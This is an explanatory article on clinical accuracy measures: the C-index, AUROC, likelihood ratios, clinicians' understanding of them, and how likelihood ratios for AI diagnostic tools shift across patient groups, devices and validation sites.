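Therneau and Atkinson explain the concordance index with an imagined experiment. A doctor or a model sees one pair of patients at a time and predicts which of the two will have the event first, guessing when unsure. A doctor who knew the answer for half the pairs and guessed on the rest would be right 75% of the time (50% plus half of the other 50%), for an index of 0.75. To reach 0.55, the doctor would need to know the answer for only one pair in ten. Therneau and Atkinson find values of 0.5 to 0.55 unimpressive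 because somebody with almost no medical knowledge could pick out a few obvious pairs and guess on the others.

The C-index, like the AUROC, measures how well a model orders pairs of patients, so a value of 0.75 does not mean that the model is right about 75% of patients. To call a single predicted risk, such as 0.4, right or wrong, researchers would need a threshold for "high risk" and a time by which the event should have happened. The C-index uses neither. Suppose they choose two and a half years. If high risk means 0.5 or more, the model is right only about A and E, or 40% of the patients. If high risk means 0.8 or more, it is right about everyone except B, or 80%, though the C-index is still 0.75.

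Whether a concordance index of 0.75 is good depends on the task. *Limited clinical utility of a machine learning revision prediction model*, a study of repeat hip surgery, states that most clinically useful prediction models score between 0.65 and 0.8. Some guidelines require at least 0.7. Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article*, a summary of work by Hartman and colleagues, calls this minimum arbitrary. Patients often have the event at almost the same time, so many comparable pairs contain two people with nearly equal risks. No model can be expected to order such pairs reliably, so a model may score below 0.7 even if it separates high-risk from low-risk patients well enough to guide treatment.

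### The link to AUROC and Kendall's tau

When the outcome is simply present or absent, the C-index equals the AUROC. According to *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, a pair of patients is usable for such an outcome if one had the event and the other did not. For event times, a pair is usable if the two times differ and the shorter one ended in an event, so two patients who both had the event can also be compared.

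If the outcome is a heart attack within two and a half years, two of the five patients, A and B, had it and C, D and E did not. That gives six pairs. Four are concordant, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The C-index uses the same six pairs plus two more. One is A and B, because A's heart attack came before B's. The other is D and E, because D had a heart attack at year 4 while E was still free of one. The model ordered both pairs correctly, so the C-index is 6/8, or 0.75.

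Kendall's tau is a measure of how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite rankings, through 0, for no association, to 1, for identical ones. If there are no ties and no censoring, it equals the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. The C-index is the same quantity on a different scale:

tau = 2C − 1

A C-index of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.5, and a C-index of 0.5 to a tau of 0. With ties or censoring, whether tau equals 2C − 1 depends on which pairs the denominator includes. For the five patients, (6 − 2)/8 gives 0.5, which is 2C − 1, but dividing by all ten pairs would give 0.4. Therneau and Atkinson point out that 2C − 1 always equals Somers' D, a close relative of tau that leaves out pairs whose outcomes have no clear order.

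### Why researchers use it for survival data

Common measures of prediction error, such as the mean squared error, compare each predicted time with an observed event time, which censored patients don't have. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives this as its reason for using the C-index, which can include a censored patient as the later member of a pair. Five of the eight comparable pairs in the example include C or E. Without these two patients, only three pairs would remain, two of them concordant, and the C-index would be 0.67.

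The index also needs no time horizon. To calculate an AUROC for survival data, researchers must first pick a date, and some patients' status on that date may be unknown. For instance, nobody knows whether C had a heart attack within three and a half years of the start. *Cytokine profiles as predictors of HIV incidence using machine learning survival models* lists among the index's advantages that it does not depend on a single evaluation time.

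But the length of the study still affects the result. If the researchers had stopped after two and a half years, C, D and E would all have been censored at that point. Five of the seven comparable pairs would then have been concordant, giving a C-index of 0.71 instead of 0.75. In real data the change can be systematic. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016) notes that many biological markers predict early events better than late ones, so for these markers the index depends on how long researchers follow the patients. The scikit-survival guide advises against relying on Harrell's index when doctors care about one particular period, such as the risk of death within two years.

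Researchers can also use the C-index to compare models whose outputs are on different scales, because only the order of the scores matters. The Cox model, the standard regression method for survival data, produces a relative score that can be any number, positive or negative. A random survival forest, which combines many decision trees, produces a curve of accumulated risk for each patient. The HIV study turned each curve into one score by adding up its heights at all the event times. In scikit-survival's example, which uses data on women with breast cancer, the forest had a C-index of 0.692 and the Cox model 0.688.

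One patient may have a higher predicted risk than another in the first year but a lower one over five years, so their order depends on how researchers reduce each predicted survival curve to a single number. Antolini's version of the index avoids this reduction by comparing the two patients' predicted survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event.

### Measuring what a new test adds

Researchers can answer the question that Harrell and colleagues asked in 1982 by calculating a model's C-index with and without the new test. Therneau and Watson do this for 228 patients with advanced lung cancer. A model based on age and sex had a C-index of 0.60. Adding the patients' own rating of how well they could manage daily life raised it to 0.64. The standard error of the difference was 0.02, so the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level.

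The C-index can also fall when a new variable improves a model's fit. Henderson and colleagues fitted two Cox models to data on 393 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. The first model used only the level of bilirubin in the blood and had a C-index of 0.789. The second added albumin, a blood protein. The likelihood-ratio test for nested models gave very strong evidence that albumin improved the fit (p < 2 × 10⁻¹⁰), but the C-index fell to 0.771.

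Because censoring and ties can distort the index, Henderson and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar datasets of 250 patients without censoring or ties. The larger model fitted significantly better in 93% of the datasets, and in 13% of those the C-index still fell. This can happen because a Cox model is fitted to make the observed events as probable as possible, which usually improves the ranking of patients but doesn't have to. Henderson and colleagues see no reason to use the index. That is a harsh conclusion about a measure of ranking, but their results mean that an unchanged C-index is weak evidence that a new test adds nothing.

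### Equal AUROCs, unequal likelihood ratios

Like the diagnostic odds ratio, the AUROC can be identical for two tests with very different likelihood ratios. For example, one test might have a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.95, and another a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55. If both tests give only positive or negative results, and ties count as half, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.75 for each test.

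| | Sensitivity 0.55, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LR+ | 0.55/0.05 = 11 | 0.95/0.45 = 2.1 |
| LR− | 0.45/0.95 = 0.47 | 0.05/0.55 = 0.09 |
| Pre-test probability of 20%, positive result | 73% | 35% |
| Pre-test probability of 20%, negative result | 11% | 2% |

The first test is better for confirming a disease and the second for ruling it out, but they have the same AUROC. The AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, and the first test's false negatives lower that average by exactly as much as the second test's false positives do.

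The C statistic also does not show whether the same score means the same future risk in different groups of patients. *Evaluating Discrimination of Risk Prediction Models* (Pencina and D'Agostino, 2015) discusses a study of CHA2DS2-VASc, a points score for stroke risk, in patients with heart failure. The study tested how well the score predicted stroke, other blood clots and death. Its C statistics were between 0.62 and 0.71 in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and between 0.63 and 0.69 in those without it, so by that measure the score worked about equally well in both groups. But among patients whom the score classed as low risk, between 24% and 39% of those with atrial fibrillation had one of these events within five years, compared with between 19% and 27% of those without it. A "low risk" result was therefore less reassuring for patients with atrial fibrillation.

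## Whether clinicians prefer and understand these measures

Studies of practising doctors give little support to the belief, held by many people who write about diagnosis, that doctors find likelihood ratios more natural than sensitivity and specificity. Few doctors use the ratios or can define them, and experiments have had mixed results on whether the ratios improve doctors' estimates. Mainly researchers use the C-index, and nobody seems to have tested whether clinicians interpret it correctly.

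### The case for likelihood ratios

The editors of NEJM Clinician, which summarizes studies for doctors, leave out most statistics because they find them rarely applicable at the bedside. They make an exception for likelihood ratios, which in their experience are "much more useful in clinical reasoning" than sensitivity and specificity. Nunes de Alencar (2026) argues in an opinion piece that the ratios express a test's accuracy in a form better suited to clinical reasoning, although sensitivity and specificity remain the dominant measures.

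Advocates point out that doctors can apply a likelihood ratio directly to the result in hand, whereas sensitivity describes people already known to have the disease. The ratio also combines sensitivity and specificity, either of which can mislead on its own. Medical students learn the mnemonic SnOut, meaning that a negative result on a sensitive test rules the disease out. But First10EM's *the sensitivity and specificity are lying to you*, an emergency physician's article, describes a test with a sensitivity of 90% that doesn't change the probability of disease. This happens when the specificity is 10%, because a negative result then occurs in 10% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, giving an LR− of 1.

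Advocates also like being able to set the pre-test probability separately for each patient. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests for a build-up of fluid in the brain, says this makes the ratios particularly useful for individual diagnoses. The calculation is unnecessary when the diagnosis is already clear. *Likelihood ratios*, an article about glaucoma, gives the example of a patient with very high eye pressure and obvious damage to the optic nerve, and recommends the ratios for doubtful cases, such as suspected early glaucoma.

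These reasons why doctors should use likelihood ratios don't show that doctors want to. *Refining Clinical Diagnosis with Likelihood Ratios* (Grimes and Schulz, 2005) recommended the ratios but noted that doctors underused them.

### Use and understanding among doctors

Reid, Lane and Feinstein (1998), in *Academic Calculations versus Clinical Judgments*, telephoned a random sample of 300 practising physicians in the United States. Two used likelihood ratios, three used ROC curves and eight did formal calculations with Bayes' theorem. The main reason for not using likelihood ratios or ROC curves was unfamiliarity (cited by 97%), and the main reason for not doing the Bayesian calculations was impracticality (74%).

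More of the 300, 174 in all, said they used sensitivity and specificity, but 165 of the 174 did not use them in the recommended way. They judged a test by how often its results had been right in patients later found to have the disease or to be free of it. Reid and colleagues thought this direct method deserved further study as a practical alternative.

The survey is almost 30 years old, and it is better evidence of familiarity than of preference, because a doctor who doesn't know what a likelihood ratio is can't have a preference between it and sensitivity.

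*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies published up to September 2013. One of them found that 76% of French academic physicians could define sensitivity and 80% specificity, but only 17% could define the LR+. Whiting and colleagues caution that this may reflect unfamiliarity with the ratio and doesn't prove that it is harder to understand.

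Doctors' own accounts of what they understand are also unreliable. In another of the 24 studies, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. When researchers interviewed them, only one could define any of these measures.

Estimating the probability of disease correctly is more important than knowing a definition. In 13 of the studies, researchers gave participants a pre-test probability and a test's sensitivity and specificity, and asked for the post-test probability. Between 0% and 61% of participants answered correctly, depending on the study. Most overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In a study of negative results, 56% gave a post-test probability higher than the pre-test probability, although a negative result should lower it.

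### Experiments with different formats

Six of the studies in the review tested whether likelihood ratios lead to better estimates than sensitivity and specificity. The estimates were better with likelihood ratios in three studies and worse in two. In the sixth, they were similarly poor with either format, although the review's abstract counts this study as a third result against likelihood ratios.

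A randomised trial published by Puhan, Steurer and Bachmann in 2005 compared three ways of describing a test's accuracy to physicians, who then estimated post-test probabilities for positive and negative results. One description gave sensitivity and specificity as numbers, and another expressed the likelihood ratios in words. The third was a row of five circles, with more circles coloured black for results that changed the odds more strongly. According to Whiting and colleagues, the verbal ratios did no better than the numbers, while the circles improved the estimates.

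*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger trial with 874 doctors recruited through a British medical website. The researchers invented a disease, Green syndrome, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The doctors read about a patient with a pre-test probability of 50% and a positive result on a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The text also stated the LR+ of 6 and the LR− of 0.44. One group received only this text, and the other three also received a visual aid.

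| What the doctors saw | Doctors | Correct post-test probability | Would treat the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 255 | 12% | 56% |
| Text and Fagan's nomogram | 194 | 26% | 58% |
| Text and a natural frequency tree | 207 | 35% | 64% |
| Text and a probability-modifying plot | 218 | 40% | 65% |

This was about as easy as a calculation with a likelihood ratio can be. The pre-test odds are 1 and the ratio is 6, so the post-test odds are 6 and the probability is 86%. Yet only 30 of the 255 doctors given only the text came within one percentage point of that answer. Just printing the ratio in a paper is therefore unlikely to help most readers. But the trial can't show whether the ratio is better than sensitivity and specificity, because all four groups received all of these figures.

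The doctors could have used Fagan's nomogram to draw a line from 50% through a ratio of 6 and read off 86%. The probability-modifying plot has the pre-test probability on the horizontal axis, the post-test probability on the vertical axis and one curve for each test result. A doctor goes up from 50% to the curve for a positive result and then across to 86%. The curves already include the likelihood ratio, so the doctor doesn't need to know what the ratio is.

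The tree showed 1,000 imaginary patients, 500 of them with the disease. Of the 500 with the disease, 300 tested positive, as did 50 of the 500 without it, so 300 of the 350 positive results were correct. Of the 206 doctors who saw the tree, 173 correctly identified the 300 true positives, but at least 100 of these 173 gave the wrong probability.

The format also affected what the doctors said they would do. The odds of choosing treatment were 1.49 times as high among doctors given the plot as among those given only the text (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.16). The difference disappeared after Ben-Shlomo and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's estimate of the post-test probability, so the plot probably changed the decisions by changing the estimates. The effect in a clinic could differ, since the doctors were volunteers and the patient was imaginary.

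### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are counts of people, such as the number of women who have cancer and test positive. For example, 1% of women might have breast cancer, with positive mammograms in 80% of women with cancer and 10% of those without it. As natural frequencies, these probabilities become 10 of 1,000 women with cancer, of whom 8 test positive, and 990 without cancer, of whom 99 test positive. The reader can see that only 8 of the 107 women with positive results, or 7%, have cancer.

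Five studies in Whiting and colleagues' review found that health professionals made better estimates with natural frequencies than with probabilities. In two of these studies, they also spent 25% longer on problems presented as probabilities. One randomised trial tested both formats with and without a visual aid, and adding the visual aid helped more than switching to natural frequencies. The share of correct answers was 23% with probabilities alone, 48% with natural frequencies alone, 68% with probabilities and a visual aid, and 73% with natural frequencies and a visual aid.

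The drawback of natural frequencies is that each set of counts applies to only one pre-test probability. For a woman with a 5% chance of cancer, the doctor would have to start again with 1,000 women, 50 with cancer and 950 without. The test would be positive for 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so her probability of cancer after a positive result is 40/135, or about 30%. The likelihood ratio is 8 for both groups.

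*Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, an article about heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, describes a way to combine the two approaches. The doctor imagines a bag of tickets, some marked "occlusion", and multiplies the number of marked tickets by the likelihood ratio of each new finding. If 10 of 100 tickets are marked and a finding has a ratio of 6, the bag then holds 60 marked tickets and 90 others, so the probability of a blocked artery is 60/150, or 40%.

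### McGee's rule

McGee's *Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002) attributes the rare use of likelihood ratios in practice to the need to convert between probabilities and odds. McGee proposed a rule that avoids the conversion. A ratio of 2 adds about 15 percentage points to the probability of disease, a ratio of 5 adds about 30, and a ratio of 10 adds about 45. The inverse ratios, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, subtract the same amounts. WikEM's *Likelihood ratios*, a reference page for emergency physicians, repeats McGee's warning that the rule is inaccurate for pre-test probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

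The table compares the rule with the exact answer, which is in brackets.

| Pre-test probability | LR of 2 | LR of 5 | LR of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% (2%) | 31% (5%) | 46% (9%) |
| 10% | 25% (18%) | 40% (36%) | 55% (53%) |
| 30% | 45% (46%) | 60% (68%) | 75% (81%) |
| 50% | 65% (67%) | 80% (83%) | 95% (91%) |
| 70% | 85% (82%) | 100% (92%) | 115% (96%) |

For likelihood ratios above 1 and pre-test probabilities between 10% and 50%, the rule is never wrong by more than about eight points. But its stated range of 10% to 90% is too wide for strong results, since a ratio of 10 would take a patient from 70% to an impossible 115%. For ratios below 1, the rule fails at low probabilities instead. A ratio of 0.1 would take a patient from 30% to −15%, when the correct answer is 4%.

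The justification on the WikEM page is that a probability below 10% or above 90% usually settles the diagnosis, so doctors don't need another test. That reasoning doesn't apply to screening, where almost everyone has a low pre-test probability and the purpose is to find the exceptions. In Blum and colleagues' mammography data, 0.6% of the Siemens mammograms came from women with cancer, and the AI tool's LR+ at the higher threshold was about 7. McGee's rule would put the probability of cancer after a positive result above 30%, but the actual probability was about 4%.

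### Estimating the pre-test probability

A doctor who can use a likelihood ratio still needs a reasonable pre-test probability. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a study of 414 family physicians in Istanbul. For one patient, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, when the evidence supported 0.2%. No choice of accuracy measure would correct an error this large. With an LR+ of 10, a positive result raises a pre-test probability of 10% to 53%, but raises one of 0.2% to only 2%.

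Doctors may also give the pre-test probability too little weight. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026) presented 142 surgeons with eight clinical scenarios. Each had four possible answers, ranging from one that ignored the pre-test probability to a fully Bayesian one that updated it properly. The surgeons chose the fully Bayesian answer 29% of the time, and none chose it in all eight scenarios. In a scenario about the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, only 11% gave a low pre-test probability its proper weight against a positive CT scan.

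Parisien and colleagues suspect that the average surgeon would do worse, because the surgeons in their sample were mostly experienced academics interested in research. They also note that mixed reasoning isn't always a mistake, since experts may adapt their approach to the situation.

### Clinicians and AI tools

Much less is known about how doctors interpret the accuracy figures of AI tools. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, most research on health professionals and AI examines whether they accept and are willing to use the tools, and seldom tests whether they can evaluate a model's performance.

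Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians felt that the AUROC wasn't informative enough without more context. Some wanted sensitivity and specificity at thresholds relevant to treatment, and participants in both groups suggested explaining these as false positives and false negatives. One clinician said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 still isn't good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. An AI expert admitted that developers often try to maximize the AUROC.

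Physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted to judge AI by its accuracy, error rates, false positives, negative predictive value and reproducibility. Neither group asked for likelihood ratios. These are small interview studies, and people tend to ask for measures they already know, so this isn't evidence that doctors would reject likelihood ratios if someone explained them.

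Some authors apply likelihood ratios to AI. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, an article in German, calculates an LR+ of 3.85 and an LR− of 0.26 for a tool with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. It also describes the values in words, calling an LR+ of 5 to 10 moderate evidence and one of 2 to 5 weak. Whiting and colleagues' review provides some support for describing the values in words. In one of the three studies that favoured likelihood ratios, the researchers replaced the numbers with five categories from "quite useless" to "very strong".

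### Who chooses the C-index

Researchers report C statistics far more often than likelihood ratios. *Prediction models for child and adolescent mental health* reviewed 100 papers, of which 75 reported a C statistic or AUROC, 40 reported sensitivity, and only 3 reported an LR+. *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (2025) reviewed 48 studies of models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and molecular data, and 39 reported a C-index.

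In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) survey the measures used in 92 survival papers and speculate about why researchers keep to the standard ones. They suggest that authors want to compare their results with earlier work, that reviewers expect the usual figures, and that in some situations no widely accepted alternative exists. None of these reasons involves doctors asking for the C-index.

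Researchers also choose the index because they consider it easy to understand. *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions*, a study of breast cancer survival, gives its "simple yet clinically meaningful interpretation" as a reason for using it. Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The index of prediction accuracy*, agree that concordance measures are fairly easy to interpret for pairs of patients, and presume that this explains their popularity. But they consider the index of little value to doctors, who counsel one patient at a time. A man with prostate cancer, for example, wants to know his own chance of progression within three years, and his doctor can't judge from the index how far to trust a model's estimate of it. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* notes that the size of an improvement from one model to another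 is also hard to interpret in terms of clinical decisions.

No published study seems to have tested whether clinicians interpret a C-index correctly, and Whiting and colleagues found none that tested clinicians' understanding of the AUROC. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch interviews, in which one clinician could work out what the performance measures meant each time but couldn't immediately say whether a value was good.

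## Why a likelihood ratio can change from one group of patients to another

Advocates of likelihood ratios often say that the ratios, unlike predictive values, don't depend on how common a disease is. The article *clinical utility of likelihood ratios* argues that this is because the ratios are calculated from sensitivity and specificity, which it describes as relatively stable. If so, a doctor can apply a ratio from a published study to a patient anywhere.

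A test's likelihood ratios don't depend on prevalence if its results have the same distribution among people with the disease wherever doctors use it, and the same is true among people without the disease. If a clinic sees twice as many sick patients of the same kind, the test's true positives and false negatives both double, so its sensitivity stays the same. The simulated patients in the scikit-learn example met this condition, which is why the ratios barely changed with prevalence.

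van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect this. In most diagnosis the disease causes the findings, as a heart attack causes chest pain and changes in the electrocardiogram. Two hospitals may see heart attacks at different rates, but if a heart attack produces the same findings in both, the likelihood ratio carries over.

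A likelihood ratio measured in one group of patients doesn't apply to another if the new setting changes the findings, for example because the hospital has a different scanner. The ratio can also change if the patients counted as having the disease are a different mix of cases.

### Severity and look-alike conditions

Tests usually find advanced disease more easily than early disease. Suppose a tool detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, with a specificity of 90%. In a specialist hospital where 80% of cases are advanced, its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. In a general practice where only 20% are advanced, its overall sensitivity is 67%.

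The people without the disease can differ too. Some may have another condition that looks similar, and among them the tool's specificity might be only 80%. The table gives the ratios for each group and the probability of disease for a patient with a pre-test probability of 20%.

| Patients tested | LR+ | LR− | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases advanced | 8.8 | 0.13 | 69% | 3% |
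| 20% of cases advanced | 6.7 | 0.37 | 63% | 8% |
| 20% of cases advanced, and everyone without the disease has a look-alike condition | 3.4 | 0.41 | 46% | 9% |

The tool is the same in all three rows. The milder cases mainly make a negative result weaker evidence against the disease, and the look-alike conditions mainly make a positive result weaker evidence for it.

This is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent a test. Differences other than severity also matter. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (Barton, Ethier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a blood test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody that many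 people with rheumatoid arthritis have. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common in patients who fell ill at an older age, so the test's sensitivity depends on the patients' ages.

Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that the conditions for stable ratios are rarely met, because many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when fasting blood glucose is 7.0 mmol/L or more. A small measurement error can put someone with a true value of 6.9 or 7.1 on the wrong side, but would not change the result for someone at 5 or 12. A test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off.

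Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the true values clustered around a single peak, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, for an LR+ of 17. In the other, sick and healthy people formed two separate peaks, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, for an LR+ of 98. Prevalence can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both populations.

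A study can create two such peaks artificially by recruiting obviously sick patients from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. The LR+ is 32 in the first study and 9 in the second. For a patient with a pre-test probability of 10%, the estimated probability of infection after a positive result would be 78% based on the first study and 50% based on the second.

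### Evidence from established tests

*Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and bayes' theorem* (Moons, van Es and colleagues, 1997) examined the exercise test for coronary artery disease in 295 patients, using angiography as the reference standard. Sensitivity was 64% in men and 30% in women, while specificity was 89% in men and 97% in women. These figures give an LR+ of about 6 for men and 10 for women, and an LR− of 0.40 for men and 0.72 for women. A negative test was therefore weak evidence against the disease in men and even weaker evidence in women.

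Usher-Smith and colleagues report that the LR+ across all the subgroups ranged from 3.8 in patients with a systolic blood pressure above 140 mm Hg to 17.0 in patients at or below 140. With a pre-test probability of 20%, a positive result would mean a 49% chance of disease for a patient in the first group and 81% for one in the second. Some of this gap could be due to chance. Only 88 of the patients were free of the disease, so the ratio of 17.0 depends on at most three false positives.

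Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity had a statistically significant association with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. Even at the low end of that range, a 20-point rise in prevalence would go with a drop in specificity from, for example, 95% to 93%. For a test with 90% sensitivity, that drop lowers the LR+ from 18 to 13.

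Referral is a likely reason that specificity differs between groups of patients. By the time patients reach a specialist, other doctors have already sent home many of those who were obviously healthy, so the remaining healthy patients are harder to distinguish from the sick ones. Prevalence can't be the direct cause, because specificity is calculated only from people without the disease.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found large differences of this kind in the cervical smear test. All 1,781 women in their data also had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Of the women attending routine screening, 5% had precancerous changes or cancer, compared with 62% of the others, who had been referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear.

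| Women tested | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Negative for human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64% | 93% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| Positive for HPV | 95% | 76% | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Under 35 | 89% | 92% | 11.7 | 0.12 |
| 35 or older | 88% | 87% | 6.8 | 0.14 |

Part of the difference between screening and referral came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists reread the smears without knowing the women's histories, the LR+ was 9.0 in screening and 3.9 in referral. After Elie and Coste also accounted for age and HPV, setting had no independent effect on the ratios.

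Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" for a change in sensitivity or specificity, and "spectrum bias" for one that also changes the likelihood ratios and so the post-test probability. In the original readings, age had only a spectrum effect after adjustment for HPV and setting. The distinction is useful because a rise in sensitivity can offset a fall in specificity without changing LR+. For example, a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an LR+ of 6, and so does a test with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

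But the LR− of those two tests is 0.44 and 0.12. For any test that carries information, the two ratios together determine both sensitivity and specificity:

specificity = (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−)

sensitivity = LR+ × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one likelihood ratio must also change. The result for age therefore means that the study didn't detect a change in the ratios, which is weaker than showing that they stayed the same.

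### New devices and old thresholds

With AI tools, the ratio can change even when the patients are similar, because it also depends on the machine that took the image and on the chosen threshold. Blum and colleagues ran the same mammography tool on images from three devices in one Swiss screening programme. The results below use the same threshold of 23 for all three.

| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
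|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 76.9% | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| GE | 90.5% | 77.6% | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Philips | 65.7% | 95.4% | 14 | 0.36 |

The women had similar ages and breast density, but the median score was 3 on the Philips device, compared with 10 on the Siemens and 8 on the GE. A threshold of 23 was therefore much stricter for Philips images. The tool's manufacturer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices, and Blum and colleagues suspect that this is why the Philips scores were lower.

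Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 changed the LR+ to 9.6 and the LR− to 0.25. The tool still missed 8 of the 35 cancers on that device, so the new threshold solved only part of the problem. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were so few cancers, but the difference in scores is clear.

A threshold can also go out of date. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. When the trial began in late 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

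The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the older images and the trial, so the system still ranked cases well. But nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so the share flagged is almost equal to the false positive rate. If that rate doubles and sensitivity stays the same, the LR+ halves.

### External validation

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places that had no part in its development. *Finding Holes* (Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues, 2026) reports the external validation of an AI model for detecting cribriform growth, a sieve-like pattern in prostate cancer that indicates a poor prognosis. The model and its threshold of 0.5 stayed fixed throughout. The "familiar" slides below came from laboratories or scanners that had also supplied training data.

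| Slides | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 261 | 92% | 93% | 13 | 0.09 |
| External, all sites | 266 | 90% | 70% | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 73 | 100% | 49% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Poland | 137 | 89% | 67% | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 56 | 73% | 96% | 16 | 0.29 |

If a pathologist thinks a slide has a 20% chance of containing the pattern, a positive result raises it to 77% with the familiar LR+ and to 43% with the external one. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.90. The external LR+ is also an average across sites that differ widely, although the Swiss LR+ depends on just two false positives among 45 slides.

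Szolnoky and colleagues attribute part of the fall to how they chose the slides. At some sites, other pathologists picked slides that seemed to show cribriform growth, and an expert then reclassified some of them as negative. The negative group therefore had unusually many difficult slides. Borderline cases made up 38% of the false positives, compared with 14% of the true negatives. The LR+ might be higher than 3.0 in an ordinary series of patients with high-grade cancer.

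The choice of test cases can also make a tool look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that test sets assembled by vendors may contain more obvious disease, or better images, than clinics see.

A model's LR+ can improve in a new hospital while its LR− gets worse. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* describes a model that searches for skin cancer in tissue removed during an operation. On slides from its own hospital, it had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 93.9%, which gives an LR+ of about 16 and an LR− of about 0.01. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, sensitivity was 80.7% and specificity 99.0%. The LR+ rose to about 80, which made a positive result more convincing, but the LR− rose to 0.19, which made a negative result much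 less convincing. With a pre-test probability of 50%, the chance of cancer after a negative result rose from 1% to 16%.

Averages over many tools can make the problem look small. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies with internal and external test data. The LR+ calculated from its results is between 10 and 11 for both, but the LR− is 0.07 for internal data and 0.16 for external data. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, average sensitivity was 92% in studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, which estimates where the sensitivity in a new study would fall, ran from 32% to 99%. A hospital about to install one particular tool can therefore take little reassurance from the small average drop.

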